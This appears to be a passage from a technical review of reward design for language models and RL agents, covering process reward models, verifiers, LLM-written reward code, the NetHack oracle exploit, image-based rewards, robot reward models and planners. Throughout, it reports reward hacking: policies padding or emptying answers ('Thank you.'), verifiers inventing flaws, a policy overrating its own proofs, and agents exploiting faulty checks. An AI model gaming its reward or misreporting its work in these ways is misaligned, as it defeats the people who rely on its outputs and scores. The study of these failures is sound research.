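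### Why DeepSeek-R1 went without step scores

While developing R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek tried a process reward model and abandoned it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that general reasoning has no clear boundaries between steps, and that it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since models may label steps poorly and people can't label enough of them. A learned step scorer also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it to keep up takes compute and complicates the training process. The process reward model was good at picking the best of several finished answers, but in large-scale training this benefit didn't justify the added compute and complexity.

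DeepSeek's account is one paragraph long and gives no figures. To support its claim that process reward models "inevitably" lead to reward hacking, DeepSeek cites a study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which examined reward models that score whole answers rather than individual steps. DeepSeek also cautions that its failure doesn't show that process reward models can't work.

### Credit from the worst step

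Three months later, *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reason why these models select answers well but train policies badly. To choose among finished answers, engineers usually rank them by their lowest step score. Training adds the step scores up, so it optimises a different quantity.

Their remedy is to use the minimum in training too. Let $w$ be the step with the lowest score in an answer of $n$ steps. Then

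$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

In the example, all three original steps get 0.2 and the five empty ones get 0. The actual program uses a smooth version, which weights each score $r$ in proportion to $e^{-r/T}$, so that low scores count most. At the paper's setting of $T=0.1$, the total is 0.202 without the empty steps and 0.205 with them.

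Summation can also do harm without padding, as an answer from one of their training runs shows. The answer had three planning steps followed by six calculation steps, some of them wrong, and the process reward model gave the wrong steps negative scores. With summation, the planning steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and all six calculation steps had negative returns. An update on these returns trains the policy to plan and never calculate. With the minimum, all nine returns were negative, and the lowest was at the first wrong step.

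Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 maths problems. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, summing the step scores made training collapse at step 25, even when a tenth of the problems also had a checked answer. The benchmark average fell from 39.5 to about 30 by step 80. Using the minimum step score instead, the model reached the same accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems in about 30% as many training steps as it needed with checked answers. The best checkpoint trained on step scores alone did about as well as the best one trained on checked answers. They report averages of 49.3 for the first and 48.3 for the second, but the five scores behind the 49.3 also average 48.3. Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, an earlier model whose training combined a different kind of step score with checked answers, averaged 48.9.

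Every run that relied on step scores alone eventually failed. In the run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the step reward rose sharply around step 270 while the share of correct answers dropped. The policy had begun to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to output nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the process reward model scoring each step using only the text up to that point, so the score for "Thank you." can't take into account that no solution follows.

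Taking the minimum probably contributes as well. An extra step can lower the minimum score but never raise it, whereas under summation any step with a positive score raises the total. The next table compares the rules on four answers, assuming that the process reward model gives "Thank you." a score of 0.9 and leaving out any reward for the final answer.

| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Minimum | Clip ($\eta=0.8$) | Delta |
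|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with a wrong step | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| The same, plus five empty steps | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, then five at 0.9 | 6.4 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| The same error in more fluent words | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Only "Thank you." | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Padding an answer raises its total only under the sum. "Thank you." gets the best available total under the minimum and under Clip, so those rules need to be used with a checker, as Gao and colleagues always did. Delta gives the first three answers the same total, so the checker has to separate right from wrong. None of the rules can correct the fluent error, because they only combine or adjust the scores they are given, and the score for that error is already wrong.

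*Reward Under Attack* (2026) suggests that this last problem is serious. When policies trained only on step scores, their scores became nearly perfect but their accuracy stagnated. The study attributes 43% of the gain in reward to style, which varied with the process reward model. One model led to elaborate but flawed reasoning, while a Qwen model led to minimal text, much like "Thank you," that avoided errors by leaving out substance.

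Adding some checked answers helps, as long as training doesn't sum the step scores. Cheng and colleagues' best checkpoint, trained with the minimum step score and checked answers for a tenth of the problems, averaged 53.3. Most of the gain over step scores alone came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%, but the combination also had the highest average on the other two starting models.

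A further run with this combination doubled the weight of the step scores. Training was stable for about 360 steps. Then the policy began to write long, repetitive answers that the checker accepted, and training collapsed within five updates. Withholding the reward from answers that a program flagged as repetitive hardly helped, because the policy repeated itself in ways the program missed. Another failure arose from the lack of clear step boundaries, which had also been a problem for DeepSeek. One way of calculating the baseline put answers with many steps at a disadvantage, so the policy learned to write its whole answer as a single step. Changing the baseline fixed this.

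### Judges that invent flaws

DeepSeek addressed bad reasoning again in November 2025, this time without step scores. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a judge, called a verifier, to read a complete proof, list its flaws and then give a single score: 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor gaps, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. A longer proof can't earn more than 1, and because the verifier reads to the end, it can detect that "Thank you." proves nothing.

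This verifier is itself a product of reinforcement learning. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier earned

$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

where $s$ is the experts' score and $s'$ the verifier's. The formula takes no account of the list of flaws. If a proof deserves 0.5 because one case is missing, the verifier can complain about a division by zero that isn't there, give 0.5 and collect the full reward. This resembles a policy that reaches the right answer through invented reasoning, except that the invention is now in the criticism. It matters because DeepSeek's system also uses the critiques to revise proofs, and an invented flaw sends the revision after a problem that doesn't exist.

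Shao and colleagues therefore added a second judge, the meta-verifier, which checks the critiques:

1. They trained a first verifier on the experts' scores, as above.
2. Experts read that verifier's critiques and scored each one 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the reported flaws existed and justified the verdict.
3. They trained the meta-verifier to reproduce these scores.
4. They continued training the verifier with the meta-verifier's score, $R_{\text{meta}}$, as an extra factor in the reward.

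$$R=R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

The format term is 1 if the reply has the required layout and 0 otherwise. Because the terms multiply, a correct verdict with an invented flaw now gets zero reward if the meta-verifier detects that the flaw is invented. The average quality of critiques on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and verdict accuracy stayed the same.

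Those quality scores come from the meta-verifier, whose scores were also part of the verifier's reward. Some of the rise could therefore come from critiques that score well without being better, and Shao and colleagues do not report experts' scores for the new critiques. Experts judged that the complete system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. But these results also depended on an extensive search, with a pool of 64 candidate proofs for each problem and 64 critiques of each proof, and no comparison isolates the meta-verifier's contribution.

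The policy that writes the proofs must also assess them. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment, which must match the verifier's verdict and satisfy the meta-verifier. A worthless proof gets 0.24 if the policy accurately reports its flaws and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. Shao and colleagues introduced this reward because the policy, when simply asked to assess its own proofs, tended to call them correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

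In the last two rounds of training, the judges also replaced the human experts in labeling proofs. The verifier wrote several critiques of each new proof, and the meta-verifier checked every reported flaw several times. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no critique found a real flaw, the proof got a 1. Unclear cases were sent to experts or dropped from the dataset.

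Repeating the critique guards well against chance oversights. If each critique has a 30% chance of finding a real flaw, eight independent critiques will all miss it about 6% of the time. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of gap, no number of critiques will find it, and the faulty proof enters the next round of training labelled as perfect. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but give no figures.

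Judges can also pad their critiques. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a judge earned reward when its critiques resembled those that people had written. The reward initially measured the share of the human points that the judge covered. The judge learned to produce too many critiques, and its benchmark performance fell. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalises surplus points, but late in training the judge began to repeat identical critiques. The reward for its critiques rose while the reward for its verdicts declined. The researchers then instructed the model that compared the critiques to check for repetition first.

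## Rewards for robots and game agents

Robots and game agents get rewards either from code that reads positions and events or from a model that evaluates what happened. Language models can supply both kinds, and they make mistakes in both.

### Reward code and its usual faults

Eureka and Text2Reward, both published in 2024, are early systems that write reward code. Eureka had GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots, then ran an evolutionary search over hundreds of candidates to find the ones that trained good policies. Text2Reward generated code from a task description and a compact summary of the environment.

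A search like Eureka's can find a good reward function without showing why the others failed. Wang, Tang and colleagues therefore labelled 49 functions that had needed revision. In 23, the main fault was reward flooding, where small repeated rewards outweigh the reward for finishing the task. In 17, the language model had misread the task or the programming interface, and the other 9 were rare or unclear cases. The sample leaves out functions that worked the first time, so it doesn't show how often reward code fails.

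The misreadings were often basic. MiniGrid numbers its actions (0 turns the agent left and 2 moves it forward), but the language model sometimes got the mapping wrong. It also used data fields that the environment doesn't provide. The printed functions look up each field with a default value, so code that looked up a nonexistent field this way would run without an error but never give the bonus.

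Flooding is easier to notice in the agent's behaviour. One function for DoorKey on the 8-by-8 grid gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the task in about 5% of episodes.

To see why such small amounts matter, suppose that an agent gets 0.05 on every step and 1 for reaching the goal, with a discount of 0.99. If it lingers for 300 steps, it collects

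$$0.05\sum_{t=0}^{299}0.99^{t}=0.05\cdot\frac{1-0.99^{300}}{1-0.99}\approx 4.8$$

If the agent reaches the goal at step 40, the step bonuses are worth 1.65 and the goal is worth 0.67, for a total of 2.3. With these episode lengths, lingering earns more than reaching the goal whenever the bonus exceeds about 0.011 per step, so even a bonus of 0.02 is nearly twice the threshold. The better the training algorithm works, the more reliably the agent will avoid the goal. As with the empty reasoning steps in the previous section, the agent is rewarded for length.

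### Why one-time bonuses are safer

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that an extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it has this form:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state before an action, $s'$ is the state after it, and $\Phi$ is the potential, a number that the designer assigns to each state. It should be higher for states closer to the goal. When we add up these rewards over an episode of $T$ steps, everything between the first and last state cancels:

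$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the shaping rewards add the same total, $-\Phi(s_0)$, to every episode. The agent learns sooner that picking up the key helps, but no route becomes more valuable than before.

In DoorKey, the potential could be 0.2 once the agent has picked up the key, plus 0.3 once it has opened the door. The potential then rises by 0.2 at the first pickup, which is nearly the same as a one-time bonus of 0.2. The formula would add 0.198 at the pickup, then subtract 0.002 on each later step and the rest at the end. A one-time bonus omits these deductions, so it changes the total reward, but the agent can't increase the bonus by waiting.

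A per-step bonus doesn't fit the formula. Under the formula, ignoring discounting, an agent that walks in a circle returns to the same potential, so its gains and losses cancel. With a per-step bonus, it gains reward on every lap.

The table compares the discounted totals of two agents. Both pick up the key at step 10. One opens the door at step 25 and reaches the goal at step 40, while the other stands still with the key until the episode ends at step 300.

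| Extra reward | Reaches the goal | Stands still |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0 |
| Exact potential-based shaping | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.2 once for the key, 0.3 once for the door | 1.08 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 on every step | 2.32 | 4.75 |

### Debugging the code

Wang and colleagues use a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write and debug reward functions. The model writes a function, and an agent trains on it for 500 episodes. A program then applies fixed rules to the results. It reports reward hacking if the mean reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, and it reports that the bonuses are too weak if both are below 0.1. The language model receives its old code, the results, any warnings and a standing list of common faults, and writes a new version. After up to three rounds, a fresh agent trains for 3,000 episodes on the final version.

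These are the average success rates over ten runs:

| Task | No shaping | Code from one attempt | Code after debugging | Code written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 5-by-5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey, 8-by-8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

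On the small DoorKey grid, reward code that the language model wrote in one attempt made an easy task harder. On the larger grid, the success rate of agents trained with such code had a standard deviation of 47 percentage points, so most runs must have ended near 0% or near 100%. When Wang and colleagues trained ten agents on the same reward function, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so whether an agent learned the task depended almost entirely on which function it got.

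In one DoorKey example, the first reward function, written before debugging, gave one-time bonuses for the key and the door, plus 0.01 for every step the agent held the key while the door was still closed. Opening the door ended this per-step reward. The agent succeeded 29% of the time in the short test run. The final function had no per-step reward for holding the key, and its agent reached 99%. Wang and colleagues also credit its new tracking of how far the agent has moved across the grid, but in the code they print, the tracking only updates stored numbers and never affects the reward. The gain more likely came from removing the per-step reward, perhaps helped by a new penalty for staying in one place for more than 60 steps.

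It's also unclear how much the warnings contributed. Wang and colleagues tried giving the language model less information:

| Information given after each test run | DoorKey, 8-by-8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Results and the list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Results, list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The differences between the last two rows are within the noise, so much of the improvement may come from standing advice such as "do not add per-step bonuses", which needs no diagnosis. Writing three functions and keeping the one that does best in a short test reached 92.3% on DoorKey and 60.1% on KeyCorridor, results that are also statistically indistinguishable from those of full debugging. Longer training without shaping did much worse, at 4.7% and 12.9%.

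The KeyCorridor result is the less reliable of the two main results. The median run reached 100%, but one run reached only 19%. In a separate test with five runs per condition, removing the environment's text descriptions of events raised the average from 55% to 87%. Some of those descriptions reported progress with irrelevant objects, which apparently led the language model to write worse code.

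The reward-hacking rule can also flag an agent that isn't hacking. Suppose the key and the door pay 0.2 and 0.3 once each, and an agent always opens the door but reaches the goal only 10% of the time. Its mean reward is 0.6, so the program reports reward hacking, although the agent has learned the first two parts of the task. This might explain why removing the rule raised KeyCorridor from 71% to 100% in a test with only three runs.

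The rule failed completely on locomotion, where simulated robots learn to run or hop. These tasks have no yes-or-no success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero alongside rewards of around 2,000 and reported reward hacking in every round. In response, the language model removed useful parts of the reward. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the debugged reward gave an average return of 525, compared with 882 for the environment's ordinary reward over the same number of episodes. Wang and colleagues then replaced the rule with one based on whether returns are rising or falling. This stopped the false alarms but didn't reliably improve performance.

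### The oracle that wasn't there

A language model can also judge events directly. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, did this in NetHack, a difficult dungeon game that displays short messages such as "The door opens." They showed pairs of messages to Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and asked which was better for a player. A small reward model, $r_\phi$, then learned to score messages so that

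$$P(\text{message 1 preferred})=\frac{e^{r_\phi(1)}}{e^{r_\phi(1)}+e^{r_\phi(2)}}$$

During play, the agent gets this score for each message, unless the score is below a threshold. The program also divides the score by $N^\beta$, where $N$ is how often the message has appeared in the current episode. This limits reward flooding from repeated messages. With $\beta=1$, a message's tenth appearance would earn a tenth as much as its first.

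The reward worked well in some respects. Agents trained only on it got higher game scores than agents trained on the game score itself. They also survived longer and were less likely to kill their pet.

The problem appeared in the oracle task, which gives a reward of 50 when the agent finds a character called the oracle, more than five levels down. An agent trained on both rewards together succeeded about 30% of the time, but almost never left the first level. It survived until it met a yellow mold, then killed the mold and ate the corpse, which makes the player hallucinate and see monsters as other characters. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the oracle, and the environment recorded a success.

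Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition because two rewards that lead to good behaviour separately lead to bad behaviour when an agent optimises them together. The term fits what they observed, but it understates the flaw in the task reward. The environment's check looked at how a character appeared to the player, so the loophole existed before the second reward was added. Agents trained on the task reward alone made no meaningful progress and never came close to exploiting it. The second reward, which came from Llama's preferences, gave the agent the survival skills it needed, and so increased exposure by making the policy more likely to trigger the checker's mistake.

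Klissarov and colleagues also tried fixing the check so that success no longer counted during hallucination. The agent still did well, though its success rate was lower. When they reworded Llama's instructions but kept nearly the same meaning, the agent instead went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. That difference would have been hard to predict from the two prompts.

### Rewards from images

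Most environments don't provide a convenient message for each event. A vision-language model, which relates images to text, can score what a camera or game screen shows. Many early systems turned the agent's recent behaviour and its instruction into two lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$, and rewarded the agent for their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

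The value is high when the lists point in a similar direction. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found two weaknesses in this measure. It can score "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" as similar because most of the words match. It is also not very sensitive to order or completeness, so an agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may get a high reward after only picking up the tool. The scores stayed high when the researchers reversed behaviour sequences, swapped the order of subtasks or added "do not" to instructions.

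They then trained agents in three games with few natural rewards: Montezuma's Revenge, a MiniGrid navigation task and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game.

| Extra reward | Montezuma | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus for new observations | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Image model, current frame only | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Image model, recent behaviour | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

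In all three games, agents trained with either image-based reward did worse than agents given no extra reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent received rewards for falling off cliffs.

Huang, Liu and colleagues suspected that false positives caused most of the harm. To test this, they built two artificial rewards from exact knowledge of the game. One missed some subgoals, and the other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 at certain wrong locations. The second produced worse agents, which fits the difference between the two errors described earlier. However, the test didn't compare equal numbers of errors. It removed the rewards for a percentage of the subgoals but added false rewards to the same percentage of the whole map, which has many more locations than subgoals. The tasks also need long sequences of correct actions, which the researchers acknowledge may exaggerate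 the harm from false positives.

Their repair, BiMI, resembles the advice for reward code. The agent gets a reward only once per instruction, and only if the similarity passes a threshold $\hat q$ set from examples of correct behaviour. The amount is

$$\max\left(\mathbf{1}[\text{similarity}\ge\hat q]-p,\;0\right)$$

where the first term is 1 if the similarity passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. The second, $p$, is the fraction of steps in the previous round that passed it for the same instruction. If "climb the ladder" passed on 30% of steps, the next reward for it falls to 0.7.

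With both the repair and an exploration bonus, the two image models scored 0.267 and 0.279 in Montezuma's Revenge, well above the exploration bonus alone. They scored barely above it in MiniGrid, at 57.7 and 56.2, and far below it in Crafter, at 11.0 and 13.1. The repair reduced the harm the reward did, but adding the repaired reward was clearly worthwhile only in Montezuma's Revenge.

### When a robot opens the wrong drawer

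Those image models are old, and newer ones score robot behaviour much more accurately. *RoboReward* (2026) compared 22 models and concluded that general-purpose vision-language models weren't yet reliable in every robotic setting. Its own two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, placed first and fourth. To provide examples of failure, their training data included successful demonstrations that the researchers had cut short or paired with the wrong instruction. In training on a real robot, the larger model led to more successes than Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, though it didn't fully match rewards given by people.

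But a more accurate reward can still teach a robot the wrong thing. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle of several drawers, with the upper one already partly open. They compared rewards from RoboReward-8B and Robometer, another recent model, with a reward based on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. Before training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of episodes. In another 14.1%, it failed the task and opened the upper drawer further. The table gives the changes after training in percentage points, each with an uncertainty of about 3 to 5 points.

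| Reward during training | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |

Someone who only monitored the success rate would have thought all three rewards were working. The problem also appeared on a real robot arm, in 120 trials of each kind of policy. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before reinforcement learning, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the simulator's record. The size of the gap between the two trained versions is uncertain (the interval is about 4 to 25 points), but the result agrees with the simulation.

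Testing Robometer's accuracy beforehand wouldn't have raised an alarm either. Its AUROC for separating successes from failures was 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing. Most failures, however, were episodes in which the robot achieved little, and these are easy to recognise. For successes against wrong-drawer failures, the AUROC was only 0.54. Since wrong-drawer episodes made up 17% of all failures, the overall figure is a weighted average:

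$$0.17\times 0.54+0.83\times 0.91\approx 0.85$$

Luo and colleagues explain the training result with the formula for KL-regularised training described earlier, which multiplies each outcome's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average. Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 across all episodes, so successes and wrong-drawer failures should both become more common.

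A rough calculation gives every episode its group's average score, which is about 0.18 for the remaining failures. At $\beta=0.5$, the calculated success rate rises from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures rise from 14% to 23%, while other failures fall from 69% to 47%. The measured rates were 27% for success and 25% for wrong-drawer failures. The value of $\beta$ is only illustrative, so this similarity doesn't test the theory, but it shows that wrong-drawer failures could become more common without Robometer scoring them higher than successes. Among the two well-scored outcomes alone, the wrong drawer's measured share went from 45% to 48%, so it was mostly inherited, as the filter argument predicts.

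The robot was already opening the wrong drawer in one episode out of seven at the start, and this mistake was rewarded. It therefore didn't have to discover a way to deceive the judge, though robots may have fewer ways to do so than language models do.

A second task shows that the mistake can also become the usual outcome. The robot had to place a red cube on a block, but a similar cube sat beside it as a decoy. The original policy chose between the cubes by position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the target. In one arrangement, Robometer gave wrong stacks an average score of 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted before training that wrong stacks would increase, and the rate of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, they predicted no increase, and wrong stacks disappeared.

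Their check is therefore to label a few hundred episodes from the original policy and compare the average score of wrong-object failures with the average score of the outcomes those failures could replace. The check gave the right direction in all nine of their comparisons, seven of which they predicted before training. This is good evidence, but it covers only two simulated tasks, and the check requires someone to think of the relevant mistake in advance.

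Luo and colleagues also found a fix for training in simulation. After each episode, a program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, then renders the images again for Robometer, so opening the wrong drawer looks the same as doing nothing. With this reward, correct openings rose by 14.1 points and wrong ones by 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's record. The trained policy can then be used on a real robot, but training directly on one would need another way to produce the altered images.

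### Choosing among more candidates

A faulty score can also cause harm without any training. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 verifiers, which are systems that score a robot's behaviour, and covers their use in evaluation as well as training. One such use is best-of-N selection, in which the policy proposes $N$ short sequences of actions and the robot carries out the one the verifier scores highest. The policy doesn't change, so it can't learn to repeat a mistake as it can in training. But a larger $N$ creates more chances for the robot to carry out a bad sequence that the verifier has overrated.

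Suppose all the candidates are equally good and the verifier's errors are random, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The highest of 5 scores will be too high by about $1.2\sigma$ on average, and the highest of 75 by about $2.4\sigma$. Choosing from more candidates therefore raises the predicted score without improving the robot's performance.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested this with $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. The verifier was a physics simulator that predicted the next five control steps and scored them for safety and progress. They deliberately gave the simulator one of three faults. It misplaced objects by around 10 cm, made the simulated arm respond too weakly to commands, or made the arm respond too strongly. They ran 60 simulated cases ten times each.

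In one group of human-safety tasks, the robot used the verifier that overestimated the arm's response. It finished safely in 82% of episodes with 30 candidates and in 70% with 75, while safety violations rose from 10% to 18%. Each figure comes from only 50 episodes, but safe completions fell similarly in a larger rerun, from 77% to 64%.

Khattar and colleagues chose this group after seeing the results because it was among those with the strongest effects. But across all 60 cases and all three faults, safe completion rose from 43.8% with a single candidate to 47.0% with 75. A perfect verifier would have raised it to 49.8%. The gap between faulty and perfect verifiers was larger for safety violations, which fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the faulty verifiers and to 4.5% with the perfect one. On average, the faults removed much of the benefit of choosing among candidates but did not make the robot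 perform worse than it did with a single candidate.

The drop from 82% to 70% isn't a clear example of reward hacking, because the verifier's predicted reward for the chosen actions also fell. A pan-placement task is a clearer example. Going from 5 to 75 candidates raised the predicted reward from 0.119 to 0.196, while the correct simulator's score for the same actions fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never finished that task with the faulty verifier, but it always did with the perfect verifier and 75 candidates.

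Khattar and colleagues tested this more directly on decisions for which they had saved all 75 candidates. They considered only the candidates that the verifier predicted to be safe, and picked the one with the best progress score. This led to an unsafe action in 95 decisions when they chose from the first 5 candidates, and in 161 when they chose from all 75. A strict safety filter can't prevent these errors, because the verifier has already classified the actions as safe.

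Choosing at random among the better candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, helped somewhat. With 75 candidates and the arm's response overestimated, it raised safe completion across all cases from 47.8% to 52.2%. But the best amount of randomness depended on what was wrong with the verifier, which someone using a real one wouldn't usually know.

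## Planners that propose impossible steps

A planner's mistake affects which actions a learner tries, while a wrong score misleads it about how good an action was. A hallucinated step names an object, action or state that doesn't exist or can't be reached, such as the nonexistent red key in DoorKey. Such a step brings no reward by itself, so in that respect it is less dangerous than an accepted error. Its harm depends largely on the planner's authority, meaning how closely the learner has to follow the plan.

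### The red key under three kinds of authority

A planner can give the learner its plan as advice. *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025) adds a language model's hints to the agent's observations, then trains the policy with PPO as usual. If the hint is "fetch the red key" and the agent can't reach one, following the hint makes it wander until time runs out. When it ignores the hint, it sometimes reaches the goal, so ignoring the hint has a higher advantage and becomes more common. The agent wastes exploration while it learns this. It can learn to ignore bad hints and still follow good ones only if something in its observations distinguishes the two. Otherwise it learns how much to trust hints on average.

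The plan can also set bonuses, which the agent gets when a detector reports that it has reached a suggested subgoal. An accurate detector never reports that the agent has picked up the red key, because there isn't one, so the impossible subgoal earns no bonus and the bonuses for the other subgoals still work. A less accurate detector can do harm. Suppose the grid also contains a red ball, and the detector accepts "picked up the red ball" as a match for "pick up the red key". The agent learns to collect the ball for the bonus, and because a MiniGrid agent can carry only one object, it can't pick up the real key while holding the ball.

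In a compulsory sequence, the agent gets the next subgoal only after it completes the current one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) describes a system whose pointer to the active subgoal advances only when a detector called "Done" registers success. If an impossible subgoal, such as getting the red key, comes first, the pointer never reaches "open the door". The policy in that system still chooses its own actions, so it could in principle learn to finish the task anyway. The agent can't do this in systems that run a separate trained skill for each subgoal.

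The same system uses a language model's progress scores as the potential in potential-based shaping, so wrong scores don't change which policies are best. According to the paper, they "can only slow learning". But the agent may still not find a good policy in the time available, and on a task with a sparse reward, it may learn so slowly that it hardly seems to learn at all.

For a rough comparison, suppose an agent early in training would reach the goal in 40% of episodes without the red key in its plans, and that it follows advice half the time. These are its success rates with the red key:

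| How the plan reaches the agent | Red key in 30% of plans | Red key in every plan |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 34% | 20% |
| Bonus with an accurate detector | 40% | 40% |
| Compulsory sequence | 28% | 0% |

A planner that wrongly treats the key as red will probably repeat the mistake, so the last column is more worrying. Training can improve a 20% success rate because the agent still has successes to learn from, but at 0% it has none.

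### Five ways for a plan to fail

| Fault | Example in DoorKey | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent object | Fetch the red key | A list of the objects that exist |
| Unmet precondition | Open the door, in a plan that never fetches the key | Rules for what each step requires |
| Action beyond the learner's skill | Carry the key through a maze that the agent can't yet navigate | An estimate of the agent's chance of success |
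| Wrong order | Open the door, then fetch the key | A graph of which steps depend on which |
| Stale picture of the state | Walk through a door that has closed again | A fresh observation |

The faults need different remedies. Checking the plan against a list of valid objects would catch the red key but not the steps in the wrong order. An action beyond the learner's skill is a special case because training can fix it, so a plan that is impossible today may be a good one after another million training steps.

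Longer plans are more likely to contain a fault. If each step is feasible 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that a plan of $n$ steps is feasible throughout is

$$P(n)=0.95^{\,n}$$

This makes a ten-step plan feasible 60% of the time and a twenty-step plan feasible 36% of the time. For a twenty-step plan to be feasible 80% of the time, each step would have to be feasible about 98.9% of the time.

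A planner's errors may well be correlated, which matters a lot for replanning. If the errors were independent, at least one of three fresh ten-step plans would be feasible about 94% of the time. If they come from a single false belief, for example about the colour of the key, the third plan fails for the same reason as the first.

*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an error analysis of CUGA, a web agent that often failed on tasks of more than about ten steps. The causes included incoherent subgoals, poor replanning and drift from the original aim. These failures are consistent with the arithmetic, but the analysis groups impossible steps with other errors, so we can't use it to estimate how likely a single step is to be feasible.

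### Weighing usefulness against feasibility

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built one of the first systems to check a language model's plan against what a robot can do. The system, SayCan, doesn't let the language model write steps freely. The model instead scores every skill on a fixed list, such as "find a sponge", by how likely it is to be the right next step for the user's instruction. A value function, trained by reinforcement learning, estimates how likely the robot is to complete that skill from its current state. SayCan multiplies the two and picks the highest product:

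$$\text{score}=p(\text{right next step})\times p(\text{robot succeeds from here})$$

Suppose someone has spilled a drink and the robot can't see a sponge. Two of its options might look like this:

| Skill | Right next step | Robot succeeds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

SayCan multiplies the language model's score for each skill by the skill's estimated chance of success. This makes the robot look for a sponge first, whereas the language score alone would make it try to grasp one that isn't there. After each skill, SayCan adds the step to the prompt and chooses again, until the model selects "done".

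Ahn and colleagues tested 101 instructions in a mock kitchen and asked people whether the chosen steps would achieve each one. People judged 84% of the plans correct with the value functions and 67% without them. The value functions helped most on 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and its surroundings, raising the rate from 18% to 64%. On 15 long tasks, they raised it only from 67% to 73%, a gain of one task. Most failures on those tasks happened because the language model stopped too early, for example after bringing one object instead of two, which a feasibility estimate can't correct. The language model caused 65% of all errors, and the value functions caused 35%.

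The product also favors easy steps. A necessary but difficult skill that scores 0.5 for usefulness and 0.4 for feasibility gets 0.20, while a less useful but easy one that scores 0.25 and 0.95 gets 0.24. If a skill fails halfway, the prompt still lists it as a completed step. Only the value functions, which use the robot's new state, can then show that the prompt is wrong.

SayCan trains the value functions before planning begins, and the robot doesn't learn from the plans it carries out. The paper's results therefore show how often plans are sound, but not how unsound plans affect a learner.

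### Paying only for goals the agent reaches

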